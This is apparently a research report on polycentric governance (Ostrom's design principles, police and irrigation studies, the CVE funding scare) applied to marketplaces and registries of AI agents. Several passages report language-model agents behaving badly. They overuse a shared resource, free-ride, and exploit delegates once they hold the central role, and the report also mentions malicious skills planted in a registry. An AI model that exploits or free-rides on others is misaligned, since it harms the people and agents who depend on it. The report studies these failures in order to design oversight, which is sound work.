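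Some early critics dismissed polycentric governance as a market model, but Vincent Ostrom rejected the label because he agreed with economists that markets alone fail to supply public goods. McGinnis treats a market as an extreme case of polycentric governance, in which the parties deal with one another only through voluntary exchange. Agent owners who shop around for the cheapest registry are in a market. The arrangement becomes more than a market if the registries also agree to honour one another's suspensions and appoint a joint panel to hear appeals.

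### The rules that all the centres share

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the word "polycentric" before Vincent Ostrom did, for an order in which many independent elements adjust to one another within a general system of rules. In 1972, Ostrom wrote that he and his co-authors had "seriously neglected" those rules in their 1961 article. Even traders in a simple market need to know who owns what and need someone to enforce their contracts.

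A polycentric system can therefore include some central authority, as long as no single body has the final say over making, enforcing and changing all the rules. According to Thiel, the theory presupposes overarching rules that are not themselves polycentric, including rules about who may make rules. Vincent Ostrom also held that a mostly polycentric system can contain parts with one centre, and vice versa. The American electricity grid is such a mixture, with many operators under one legal duty.

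Vincent Ostrom did not think shared rules need a guardian above everyone else. He argued that laws need someone to enforce them, but that nobody could hold a guardian with final authority to the rules. His solution was several bodies that can each check the others, as the branches of American government do. For example, three agent registries could agree that each must suspend any agent the others have suspended, until somebody reviews the case. If one registry ignored the rule, the other two could stop accepting its records. This works only if the registries need one another's recognition. A registry whose customers all trade on its own platform may not care whether the others accept its records.

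### Police forces around Indianapolis and elsewhere

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, tested the case for merging small police forces into large ones. In Indianapolis, her team compared three suburbs that had their own small forces with similar nearby neighbourhoods patrolled by the large city force. Residents of the suburbs generally reported better service. Researchers then ran comparable studies in Chicago, St. Louis, Grand Rapids and Nashville. No large, centralised force in those studies did better across the board than small forces serving similar neighbourhoods.

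A later study covered 80 metropolitan areas. Two police forces rarely provided the same service to the same people, so there was mostly no duplication. The most efficient forces in areas with many forces produced more from the same resources than their counterparts in areas with few. But efficiency was also higher where only a few organisations supplied radio communications and crime laboratories. The best size depended on the task, since patrols gain from knowing a neighbourhood, while a laboratory has expensive equipment that a small town would seldom use.

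The same may hold for the assurance functions. A marketplace's operator knows what normal trade among its agents looks like, which helps with monitoring. But a facility for testing thousands of agents together is expensive, and most owners would need it only occasionally.

These studies did not randomly assign towns to large or small police forces, so people who choose to live in a suburb may differ from their neighbours in ways that the matching missed. Surveys of residents about their own streets also cannot show whether a good patrol stops burglaries or sends the burglars to the next town. Such displacement matters a great deal for AI agents, because an agent expelled from one marketplace may move to another.

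### Irrigation systems in Nepal

Elinor Ostrom's best-known work is about common-pool resources, such as fisheries and forests. It is hard to keep people from using these resources, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share an open pasture will ruin it, because each gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage. Many people concluded that only private ownership or government control could prevent this.

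In Nepal, farmers run some irrigation systems and government agencies run others. Wai Fung Lam compared them on the condition of the canals, the water that reached farmers at the far end, and the size of harvests. After he accounted for environmental differences, the farmers' systems did significantly better on all three. Farmer-managed systems also performed better in later work with a database of 229 systems. The farmers met every year, wrote their own rules, appointed monitors and punished people who took water out of turn.

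Legal control from above also made less difference in forests than one might expect. Tanya Hayes compared 76 protected government forests with 87 other forests in several countries and found no statistical difference in density. Another study, of 178 groups of forest users, found that forests were denser where users did more monitoring.

Monitoring may not be what makes forests dense. In a study of 95 community forests in India, those with a guard were in worse condition, which the researchers attributed to villagers hiring guards when a forest is already in trouble. Similar problems affect any comparison in which the people being studied chose their own arrangements.

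### Eight principles and how well they hold up

Elinor Ostrom first hoped to find specific rules that successful groups had in common. Her team recorded 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could do with it, but none was reliably associated with success. So she looked for more general patterns, and in 1990 she published eight "design principles" that long-lasting groups tended to satisfy and failed groups did not.

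*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the principles against 91 later studies. It drew 77 cases from the more detailed studies and recorded, where the text allowed, whether each group had succeeded and which principles it satisfied. A case fits a principle if the group satisfied that principle and succeeded, or lacked it and failed. The review split three of the principles in two, so the table below has eleven rows. This report adds the counterparts for AI agents.

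| Principle | Counterpart among agents and owners | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | Members know which owners belong and which agents act for them | 53 | 10 |
| 1b. The resource has clear limits | Members agree on what they share, such as one marketplace | 29 | 13 |
| 2a. Rules suit local conditions | Coffee orders and electricity auctions have different time limits | 25 | 5 |
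| 2b. Benefits match contributions | Owners whose agents trade most pay most for monitoring | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Users help to change the rules | Owners vote on formats, limits and tests | 36 | 13 |
| 4a. Somebody monitors | Somebody checks the agents' traffic | 50 | 13 |
| 4b. Monitors answer to the users | Owners can dismiss the monitor | 35 | 3 |
| 5. Penalties start small and grow | A warning, then a lower trading limit, then suspension | 25 | 11 |
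| 6. Settling disputes is quick and cheap | An arbitrator decides within a day who pays for the missing coffee | 32 | 10 |
| 7. Government lets users make rules | The law recognises owners' associations | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Small groups sit within larger ones | Marketplaces belong to a body that handles what crosses between them | 34 | 17 |

Every principle has at least twice as many cases for it as against it. The strongest result is that monitors answered to the users in 27 of 29 successes but in only one of nine failures. For villagers, at least, whether monitors answer to them seems to matter more than whether there are monitors at all.

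The evidence is weakest for the eighth principle, nested layers, which is unfortunate because it would let small groups of owners together govern a whole ecosystem. Nested layers were present in 27 of 31 successes and 13 of 20 failures, and this is the only row that misses the 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Adding layers evidently does not prevent failure when a group has other problems.

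The numbers in the table are less reliable than they look. Many case descriptions did not mention every principle, so each row is based on a different set of 22 to 63 cases. The same researcher usually judged both whether a group had succeeded and whether it satisfied the principle, and a researcher who knows that a group failed may more easily see flaws in its rules.

Cox and colleagues studied communities and could not say whether the principles hold at larger scales. They thought it plausible that several do, including fair sharing of costs and ways to resolve conflicts, but other scholars they cite doubt it. The review gives the principles decent support in small groups but doesn't test them at larger scales, and an open agent ecosystem would be much larger than a village.

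### Why talking helps

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researchers decide which group gets which rules. Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker gave tokens to eight participants, who could put each token into one of two markets. A token in the first market always paid 5. The second market represented the shared resource, and each token there paid 23 minus a quarter of the number of tokens the whole group put in.

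The group earns the most when it puts a total of 36 tokens into the shared market, where each token then earns 14. If a participant who put in 5 of those tokens adds a sixth, that person gains 7.5 and the other seven lose a total of 7.75. If everybody is selfish and reasons correctly, each person puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and each token earns only 7. The group then gets about 40 per cent of the extra income the shared market could have provided.

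Participants who could not communicate did even worse than this prediction, at least at first. After ten rounds, the researchers let some groups talk face to face before each member chose in private. These groups earned much more, although standard game theory predicts that talking changes nothing when nobody can enforce a promise. Members mostly kept their promises, and when the total came out too high, they scolded the cheats without knowing who they were.

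Punishment alone was less useful. When participants could pay a fee to fine one another without first agreeing on how to use the fines, they reduced overuse but spent more on punishment than they gained. Some fines looked like revenge. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90 per cent of the maximum possible return after subtracting the fines.

In an experiment with forest users in ten Colombian villages, five villages could discuss how much time to spend cutting trees. The other five got an outside rule that set the ideal amount, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for breaking it. The villages with the rule cut more than the villages that talked. A weakly enforced outside rule may be worse than discussion without a rule, perhaps because people stop feeling responsible once an inspector is in charge. This does not show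 that a well-enforced rule would also do worse.

In the same experiments, the pessimistic predictions about selfish individuals were roughly right when people didn't know one another and couldn't communicate, so we should expect self-governance to fail under those conditions.

### What carries over to AI agents

An open agent ecosystem may contain strangers who cannot identify one another. In a fishing village, everybody knows who is entitled to fish, and keeping outsiders away is often the main way to limit the catch. An AI agent expelled from a marketplace can easily return under a new name, and one owner can pose as many (a Sybil attack). Warnings that escalate to suspensions then have little force, because an agent can abandon the name attached to its bad record.

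A defender of polycentric governance can reply that the members of the group should be the agents' owners. A coffee roaster has a legal name, a bank account and customers who know it, and it cannot quickly replace all of these. Boundaries can also be flexible. Herders in the Sahel share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go. Similarly, a marketplace might let unknown agents make small purchases and reserve larger ones for agents with a known owner. This reply seems to work well for established businesses, but much less well for an anonymous person running an agent on a rented server.

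Villagers also expect to meet again, whereas two agents may deal with each other only once. But in some experiments, people cooperate more when they know the others' past behaviour, even if they have never met. A registry could carry a record of an agent's behaviour from one marketplace to another. This would substitute for acquaintance only if the agent could not escape its record by changing its name, so the identity problem has to be solved first.

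Monitoring might be easier for agents than for people. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water one section of land at a time, so neighbours can see when someone takes too much. Software could make cheating similarly visible if every order left a signed record that both sides kept. This would catch a roaster that accepts orders and never delivers, but not collusion on prices, since each sale would look normal.

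Speed is another difference. Farmers can discuss a problem at their annual meeting because a canal takes months to silt up, but agents could do a lot of harm before their owners have read the first complaint. Owners can agree in advance on limits that software applies automatically, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers, but only for dangers they have thought of.

A harder objection is that the design principles help a group govern itself for its own benefit, and some groups should not succeed at that. A cartel satisfies several of the principles if its sellers know exactly who belongs, watch one another's prices and punish discounts with gradually harsher retaliation.

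McGinnis acknowledges the general problem that some groups organise to exploit others who find it harder to organise. The polycentric remedy is to create another centre with different members, such as a buyers' association or a competition authority. This is reasonable, but somebody has to set up that centre, and customers who each lose a few cents on a purchase have little reason to do it.

### What researchers have found among agents so far

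Two papers from 2026 come close to applying this work to agent societies. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives each of the eight principles a counterpart in AI. Monitoring, for example, becomes the ability to audit where data came from and how a model behaves. But the shared resources are the data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy that people use to build and run AI, and the members are the people and institutions that pool them. This is useful for thinking about a shared testing facility, but less so for a population of agents that trade with strangers.

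In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) examines an agent society using the work of the sociologist Talcott Parsons. Ruan sets Elinor Ostrom's framework aside because it concentrates on particular sets of rules. Parsons held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides these four needs into 64 smaller functions and looks for public evidence of each in the ecosystem around OpenClaw. That ecosystem includes a registry of more than 10,700 add-on skills and Moltbook, a social network with over 770,000 registered agents, about 12 per cent of which were active during the period researchers studied.

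At most 19 per cent of the functions were present. Technical tools were common, active governance was almost absent, and Ruan found no coordination between the parts. The percentage depends on whether Parsons's list is the right one, and a yes-or-no check of public documents can miss informal habits. The lack of coordination is more informative, because it suggests that these services are fragmented in McGinnis's sense and not yet polycentric. The skill registry also lacks the first of Elinor Ostrom's principles, since anyone can publish there, which allowed attackers to plant 1,184 malicious skills.

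In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that agents can each behave well and still overuse a shared resource, such as a public database or a pool of computing power. The paper presents a position and a research agenda without new data, but earlier experiments are relevant to its argument.

In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, language-model agents fish from a shared lake and can talk between catches. The stock recovers each month unless they take too much. Even the best of the 15 models sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Overuse got worse when the researchers removed the conversations, much as it does with people, and results improved when agents had to consider what would happen if everybody did the same. The models are now old, so the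 failure rate is weak evidence about current ones, but the benefit of communication is more likely to last.

But more capable agents do not necessarily cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), some of the same researchers had models play a game in which players could gain by free-riding on others' contributions. Agents could choose between a group that allowed punishment and one that did not. Some conventional models cooperated at high levels, while OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, often withheld contributions. If that pattern persists, an arrangement among owners could stop working because some of them upgraded their agents.

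Both experiments were also kind to self-governance in one respect, which is that no agent could leave and come back as somebody else.

### Where its own scholars expect it to fail

McGinnis, who is sympathetic to polycentric governance, describes six ways in which it tends to go wrong, several of which come from the effort of organising. Every centre has to negotiate with others, and he sees no reason to expect these negotiations to be easy just because the system provides each service at the right scale. Small groups with similar interests can organise more easily than large, scattered ones, so they get more of what they want. For example, five large retailers that own AI agents could agree on a standard in a week, while a hundred thousand people with one shopping agent each might never organise to oppose it.

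Having many independent centres also means that many bodies can block a change. McGinnis's example is American health care, which grew as separate programmes met the needs of separate groups. People who already had good coverage became reluctant to risk it for a broader reform. Many supporters of Medicare, the public insurance for older people, saw it as a first step towards insurance for everyone, but its cost strengthened the opposition to going further. Large marketplaces could develop in the same way. Once each has fixed its own date format and rules for halting agents, its members have less reason to accept the trouble of adopting common ones.

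Accountability also suffers, because citizens who are unhappy with a result may not be able to tell which official was responsible and so cannot remove them. If the café chain's coffee goes missing, the marketplace may blame the registry's records, the registry may blame the payment company, and each may be partly right.

McGinnis calls coordination failure the "Achilles' heel" of polycentric governance. He advises looking for the missing institution, the body or procedure whose absence keeps people from solving a shared problem, and adding it without replacing everything else. In his account of American pollution control, some states imposed strict rules and others tried to attract industry with lax ones. National regulations then set a minimum for every state, while campaigners, customers and companies pushed standards higher in their own ways.

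## The argument that several centres are safer than one

Negotiation between several centres takes time and sometimes fails, so people who recommend them need to name a benefit that outweighs these drawbacks. They usually name one of three benefits. Several centres can draw on local knowledge and try out different rules. If one centre breaks down, another may still be working. Members who can leave for another centre also have some power over the one they are in. Some people add that several centres are harder to capture, but that depends on who is trying to capture them. It helps to keep these arguments separate because the benefits require different designs. For example, a backup registry can be an exact copy of the main one, but nobody can learn which rules work better by comparing two registries with identical rules.

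### Local knowledge and experiment

The operator of a marketplace for restaurant supplies knows that coffee orders can triple before a public holiday. If orders for electricity contracts tripled within an hour, the cause would more likely be thousands of shoppers' agents switching at once. A single rule for halting trade would be too sensitive for coffee or too slow for electricity. A central authority could write a separate rule for each trade, but it would first have to learn what the operators already know, and keep learning as the trades change.

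Nobody yet knows the best rule for either trade. If ten marketplaces of similar size each try a different threshold, a bad threshold harms about a tenth of the trade, and the other nine marketplaces can see what happened. If one authority sets a bad threshold for everyone, it harms all of the trade and has nothing to compare the result with.

In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) uses the Price equation to study the separate question of whether good rules then spread. Evolutionary biologists use this equation to split a change in a population into the part that comes from some groups growing faster than others and the part that comes from some individuals doing better than others inside each group. Harré applies it to firms and to the people and AI agents who work in them. Competition inside a group may favour selfish behaviour, while competition between groups often favours cooperation.

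The same arithmetic applies to marketplaces. Suppose a strict marketplace has 80 careful agents and 20 careless ones, while a lax one has 20 careful agents and 80 careless ones. Carelessness is cheaper, so careless agents multiply slightly faster in both. But buyers prefer the strict marketplace, which doubles in a year to 156 careful agents and 44 careless ones. The lax marketplace still has 100 agents, of which 18 are careful. The share of careful agents has fallen from 80 to 78 per cent in the strict marketplace and from 20 to 18 per cent in the lax one, but has risen from 50 to 58 per cent across the two combined. In the Price equation, growth between the marketplaces contributes 0.15 and competition inside them subtracts 0.03. Dividing the remaining 0.12 by the population's growth factor of 1.5 gives the rise of 0.08.

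This result depended on buyers noticing which marketplace was safer. If both marketplaces had grown at the same rate, the share of careful agents would have fallen to 48 per cent. Buyers could easily misjudge which is safer, since companies tend to hide their failures, and a marketplace may look safe only because it drove its careless agents elsewhere.

A central authority can run experiments too, and it may run them better. It can assign thresholds to marketplaces at random, which would rule out careful owners having chosen the strict ones, and it can make everyone report failures in the same form. But it will mostly test ideas that it already considers reasonable. An independent centre can try something that the authority considers a mistake, sometimes wrongly. The argument from experiment therefore seems fairly strong for rules whose effects stay within one marketplace, such as how long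 a coffee order stays open. It is weak for collusion or mass switching, where a failed experiment may mostly hurt people who never used the marketplace that tried it.

### A catalogue that depended on one contract

The argument for redundancy starts with multiplying the probabilities of failure. If a registry is out of service 1 per cent of the time, its users go without it for more than three days a year. Two such registries are both down for less than an hour a year, provided their failures are independent. Users benefit only if they can switch from one to the other.

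The closest precedent is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a registry that gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that a software maker, a security company and a hospital's IT department know when they are talking about the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit corporation, has run it since 1999, and the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it.

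The CVE programme is decentralised but not polycentric. More than 460 organisations could issue CVE numbers in 2025, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek, but they work within limits that the programme sets. The programme's 24-member board mostly gives advice, and MITRE has the final say, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Every issuer also relied on the same contract between MITRE and the government.

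In April 2025, MITRE disclosed that this contract was about to expire and that nobody had renewed it. For roughly a day, the programme seemed likely to shut down. CISA then used an option in the $57.8 million contract to extend it by 11 months, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025) reported MITRE's announcement that it had "identified incremental funding", and the service continued.

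Several groups had already started preparing to do without it. Board members helped set up a CVE Foundation to explore other ways of running the programme. The security firm VulnCheck reserved a block of CVE numbers to hand out if the supply stopped. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, developed its own system, and on 16 April a computer emergency team in Luxembourg announced a federated catalogue called GCVE.

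These alternatives protect against different things. VulnCheck's reserve would have helped for a time. The EU's database uses CVE numbers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*, so it is not fully independent of the catalogue it might have to replace. RSIS (2025), a research school in Singapore, proposed that partner countries keep mirrored copies of a shared database. This would keep existing entries available, but someone would still have to number new flaws.

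*GCVE* (Dulaunoy, 2026) describes a system in which each participating organisation receives its own prefix, then numbers flaws and publishes records without asking anyone for approval. The prefix keeps two organisations from issuing the same number, and GCVE reserves prefix 0 for existing CVE entries so that both kinds fit in one system. A shared directory lists the participants and where they publish. Its cryptographic signature lets users check that nobody has tampered with it, and each user decides which participants to trust. If one participant's server goes down, the others remain available.

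The directory is still central, and the Luxembourg team runs both GCVE and the main software for it. Dulaunoy answers that a directory is much smaller than a full catalogue and so easier to copy and check. GCVE's own *A Year in Review* (2025) reports that the initiative went from concept to full operation in eight months.

GCVE also gives some support to the argument from experiment. In May 2026 it published a format for marking which parts of a record an AI model wrote and whether a person had reviewed them. GCVE also lets several observers each report whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, with their evidence and degree of confidence, where a traditional list records one answer. Programs that cannot process these additions can ignore them, so GCVE could try them without first persuading the rest of the industry.

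The main catalogue's funding has meanwhile become more secure. CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract, and in January 2026 the board heard that there would be "no funding cliff in March". Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, told CSO Online that the programme used to get whatever was left over in CISA's budget and now gets its money first. The foundation is reconsidering its plans as a result. But MITRE has refused to show the contract even to a board member who asked repeatedly. As of March 2026, CISA had also had budget cuts and gone more than a year without a Senate-confirmed director.

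CISA intends to stay in charge of the cyber vulnerability programme and has argued against handing it to private bodies, saying they would have conflicts of interest. In June 2026, DiMolfetta reported a plan to write the agency's role into law (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

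The programme has to adapt to a large volume of new entries. It had published more than 67,000 in 2026 by mid-September, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a forecast of 96,000 for the year, largely because AI helps researchers find flaws faster. In September, CISA published a framework for improving the records, but it sets no targets or deadlines, according to *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026).

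Supporters of a single catalogue can fairly say that the disaster never happened. Chris Butera, a CISA official, said in September that the agency had sustained the programme for more than 25 years "without fail". The scare is good evidence that one contract can endanger a service everybody uses, but much weaker evidence about whether the alternatives would have worked, because none of them has had to take over.

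Relying on one funder is also a separate problem from relying on one catalogue. The Institute for Security and Technology wants to keep a single worldwide catalogue but have many governments, charities and companies pay for it and help run it. A registry of AI agents could likewise have one list and several funders. This would protect it from cuts to one government's budget, but not from a break-in or a bad decision at the registry itself.

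### Two numbers for one flaw

Suppose two catalogues give the same software flaw different numbers. If a hospital's scanner reports one number and the software maker's advice uses the other, hospital staff have to work out whether there is one problem or two. The Institute for Security and Technology expects defenders to have to do this work if the catalogues diverge. It also expects software makers to lose a good source of data on how common each kind of defect is.

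The work of matching catalogues grows faster than the number of catalogues. Matching every pair of *n* catalogues takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 3 for three catalogues and 15 for six. If all six instead link their entries to one common list, six sets of links are enough. GCVE's reserved prefix for CVE entries helps in this way, but only for flaws that have a CVE number.

GCVE deliberately allows several records about one flaw. One organisation may describe it, another may publish a fix, and a third may explain that its own product is unaffected. Dulaunoy relies on explicit links between the records to keep them from looking like duplicates, but accepts that independent issuers could publish misleading or malicious records. Dulaunoy's list of remaining work includes better guidance on duplicates and conflicts, and studies that compare the speed, coverage and error rates of centralised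 and decentralised catalogues. Without those studies, it is hard to measure how much harm duplicates do.

A single catalogue does not guarantee consistent records either. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), Brian Fox, whose company Sonatype tracks software components, said that people had been working around incomplete and inconsistent CVE records for decades. Another expert complained that a large and growing share of new records do not identify the affected software in machine-readable form.

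Giving one AI agent two names in a registry would probably do more damage than giving one software flaw two numbers, because a dishonest owner can use the second name to escape the agent's bad record. Confusing two agents is also harmful, since the registry may suspend the innocent one. For identification, it therefore seems better to have several bodies that can keep one shared set of names running than to have several sets of names.

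### When several bodies can stop the same agent

Halting raises a different problem, because a backup that can stop a harmful agent can also stop a harmless one. Suppose three bodies watch the same marketplace. Each misses 10 per cent of harmful agents and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. The shares of harmful and harmless agents halted depend on how many of the bodies must agree to halt an agent.

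| Who can halt an agent | Harmful agents that keep running | Harmless agents that get stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One body, with no others | 10% | 2% |
| Any one of the three | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| Only all three together | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

If any one of the three bodies can halt an agent alone, almost no harmful agent keeps running, but honest owners suffer nearly three times as many wrongful stops as they would with a single body. If all three must agree, more than a quarter of harmful agents keep running. Requiring two of the three to agree leads to fewer wrongful stops and leaves fewer harmful agents running than a single body would. Adding centres can therefore make halting safer or more dangerous, and the shared rule for combining their decisions matters at least as much as their number.

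Waiting for a second opinion also takes time. A sensible compromise might let any one body pause an agent for an hour but require a second body's agreement to extend the pause.

### What the threat of leaving can do

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that treats them badly by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Under a single authority, an owner that wants to keep its agents in the ecosystem can only complain. If there are several marketplaces, a café chain that catches one favouring a rival's orders can take its agents to another, and an operator that fears losing members has a reason to treat them fairly.

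Exit protects only those who can use it. Sellers have no reason to leave a marketplace where their agents keep prices high, and the customers who pay those prices may have nowhere else to shop. An owner with something to hide may even leave a marketplace because its monitoring is good. Exit therefore does little to remedy harm to outsiders, and at best it keeps a centre from mistreating its own members.

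Even that requires the centre to care when somebody leaves. Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, built a model of when it does. In the model, participants can stay independent or join a group. Each group has a centre, which makes the decisions, and delegates, who have handed their decisions to it. One could picture owners who share a monitoring service that one of them runs. The model uses these quantities:

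| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's main example |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Members of a group, including its centre | Varies |
| κ | Cost of running a group for one round, whatever its size | 1 |
| ℓ | What a delegate loses each round by giving up control | 0.6 |
| *d* | What the centre takes each round from a delegate it exploits | 0.4 |
| α | Chance that an exploited delegate notices and leaves at the next opportunity | 1 |
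| δ | Chance that the interaction continues after each round | 0.99 |
| *L* | Rounds for which members are locked in before they can leave | 5 |

Members split the cost evenly, so each bears κ/*m* per round, while an independent participant bears all of κ. A delegate also loses ℓ, so joining an honest group is worthwhile when κ/*m* + ℓ ≤ κ, or equivalently when *m* ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ). In the example the minimum is 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the smallest group worth joining has three members. Each delegate in it bears a total cost of about 0.93 per round, compared with 1 for an independent participant.

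The upper limit comes from the centre's temptation to exploit a delegate. The centre can take *d* in each of the *L* rounds before the delegate is free to leave. Later rounds count for slightly less because the interaction may end before they happen, so the expected gain is *d*(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ), or 1.96 in the example.

If the delegate then leaves, the remaining members have to cover the same cost, so the centre's share rises from κ/*m* to κ/(*m* − 1), an increase of κ/(*m*(*m* − 1)) in every later round. Given the chances that the delegate leaves and that the interaction lasts that long, the centre's expected loss is αδᴸ/(1 − δ) times this increase, or 95.1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) in the example.

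A self-interested centre stays honest if the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ ακδᴸ / (*d*(1 − δᴸ))

The right-hand side is 48.5 in the example, so the largest accountable group has seven members, since 7 × 6 = 42 is below that limit and 8 × 7 = 56 is above it. In a group of 30, the centre would lose only about 0.11 over the whole future if one delegate left, which would hardly deter it from taking 1.96.

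Apart from local knowledge and breakdowns, another reason for having several centres is that the centre of one big group would have no incentive to treat any single member well. One big group would, however, take the fewest resources to run. If each group must have three to seven members, 30 participants need at least five groups, because four groups of seven hold only 28. They can form at most ten, because each group needs at least three members.

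### How lock-in weakens exit

A long lock-in gives the centre more time to take from a delegate before the delegate can respond. It also delays the punishment, and the interaction may have ended by then. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate the largest accountable group for lock-ins of up to 20 rounds, and the last row below applies their formula to 50 rounds.

| Lock-in | Limit on *m*(*m* − 1) | Largest accountable group | Groups that are attractive and accountable | Centres for 30 participants |
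|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 48.5 | 7 | 3 to 7 members | 5 to 10 |
| 20 rounds | 11.2 | 3 | 3 members only | Exactly 10 |
| 50 rounds | 3.8 | 2 | None | None |

At 20 rounds the arrangement is already fragile, because thirty participants can form ten groups of three but a thirty-first would have no suitable group to join. At 50 rounds, groups small enough to be accountable are too small to be worth joining.

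For the owners of AI agents, the lock-in could be an annual contract, or the months an agent needs to build a new reputation when it can't transfer its old one. A rule that lets agents take their records with them would shorten the lock-in. Better detection would also help, because if exploited delegates leave only half the time, the largest accountable group in the main example shrinks from seven members to five.

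The small limits depend heavily on the assumption that when a delegate leaves, the centre loses only that delegate's contribution to a fixed cost. Many marketplaces also charge each seller a commission, and losing a seller's commission hurts a big marketplace as much as a small one. In the main example, adding a commission of about 0.02 per round from each delegate would be enough to keep the centre honest at any size, provided that nobody replaces the delegates who leave.

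Exit is also only one way to discipline a centre. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that audits, legal penalties, reputation or a collective walkout could keep larger groups accountable. They also cite an experiment with members of Chilean fisheries, who often formed a single group when monitoring was cheap but split into smaller ones when there was none. A large centre under good outside supervision might therefore treat its members just as well as several small centres that rely on exit would.

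### Thirty AI agents that could leave

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then tested how language-model agents behave in this game. They ran five matched pairs of simulations, each simulation with 30 agents running GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. In each pair, one simulation began with a single centre in charge of all the agents and the other began with 30 independent agents, but both then followed the same rules. Each simulation lasted 20 periods of five rounds and used the values in the main example. Every exploited delegate had to leave at the end of the period.

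Several centres emerged in all ten simulations. At least two groups of three to seven members existed at the same time in 117 of the 200 periods (55 of the 100 after a centralised start and 62 of the 100 after an independent start). The researchers call these periods polycentric based only on the number and size of the groups. The groups competed for members and had no way to settle disputes or act together, so they resembled a market more than any system the Ostroms studied.

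The groups also did not last. Agents joined large groups to save on costs, the centres exploited them, the exploited agents left, and new groups formed. Some groups grew to 14 members, twice the accountable maximum of seven. Agents spent only 24.6 per cent of their time in groups of three to seven after a centralised start, and 29.2 per cent after an independent one.

Exploitation was common under both conditions. Leaving out the first period, delegates were exploited in 52.9 per cent of their rounds after a centralised start and 42.2 per cent after an independent one. The surplus is the group's total gain compared with everybody staying independent. Centres took 91.9 per cent of it after an independent start. After a centralised start they took 104.4 per cent, so delegates as a group would have done better on their own.

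These shares look worse than they are, because even an honest centre would get a large share of the surplus. It saves on costs like everyone else but keeps control, so it doesn't lose ℓ. With the simulation's values, a perfectly honest centre gets 83 per cent of the surplus in a group of three and 36 per cent in a group of seven. Exploitation explains the rest of the centre's share, and only exploitation can explain why delegates ended up worse off overall in four of the five simulations with a centralised start.

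The researchers told every agent to maximise its own payoff, and they described exploitation neutrally as an "alternative treatment" that transfers money to the centre. The results therefore show how these models pursue an assigned selfish goal. An agent told to treat members fairly might behave quite differently. With only five pairs, the gap between the two starting conditions could also be partly chance.

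The researchers asked GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, what it would do in the situations that Luna had faced. Both nearly always volunteered to become a centre, Luna in 96.5 per cent of 4,551 situations and Sol in 99.2 per cent. They differed more in how they used the position. In 1,988 situations where a centre could begin to exploit more delegates, Sol did so 41.8 per cent of the time and Luna 31.8 per cent. But when Luna did exploit delegates, it targeted a larger share of those available, about 82 per cent compared with Sol's 74.

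Their written explanations also differed in the 440 situations where only Sol chose exploitation. Luna's mostly concerned the higher costs that would follow once delegates left, while Sol's mostly concerned how likely other agents were to replace them. These explanations do not establish what caused the decisions, but Sol's point about replacements was good.

### Why replacements matter so much

The formula for the largest accountable group assumes that nobody replaces a delegate who leaves. In the simulations, a centre could recruit new delegates at once. An agent that had left could also often return later, because its old centre had a 50 per cent chance of becoming available again each time the agent chose a group. Exit was therefore a much weaker threat in the simulations than in the theory.

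Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not calculate how much weaker, but their formulas allow it. If a replacement arrives one period after the exploited delegate leaves, the centre pays a higher share for five rounds instead of for the rest of the interaction. In a group of seven, the centre loses about 0.11 this way, far less than the 1.96 it gained. The largest accountable group falls to two members, too few to be worth joining, so under this assumption no group is both attractive and accountable.

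Replacements also undo most of the benefit of a commission. If the centre loses a delegate's commission for only one period, the commission has to be about 0.42 per round to deter exploitation. That is 20 times as much as before and more than the 0.4 the centre can take by exploiting the delegate. A popular marketplace with a queue of new sellers is in roughly this position. Exit works better if newcomers can find out why the last seller left, which depends on shared records of how centres treat their members.

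Even without replacements, the theory would show only that groups of three to seven are feasible, not that agents would settle into them. Feasible means that the participants can be divided so that every group is worth joining and every centre has a reason to be honest. An equilibrium also requires that nobody wants to move, and here somebody usually does. A delegate in an honest group of seven bears a cost of 0.74 per round, but would bear only 0.67 in an honest group of 14, so it is tempted to switch. As more delegates switch, the larger group's centre has less reason to stay honest, and a delegate that it exploits bears 1.07, more than the cost of staying independent.

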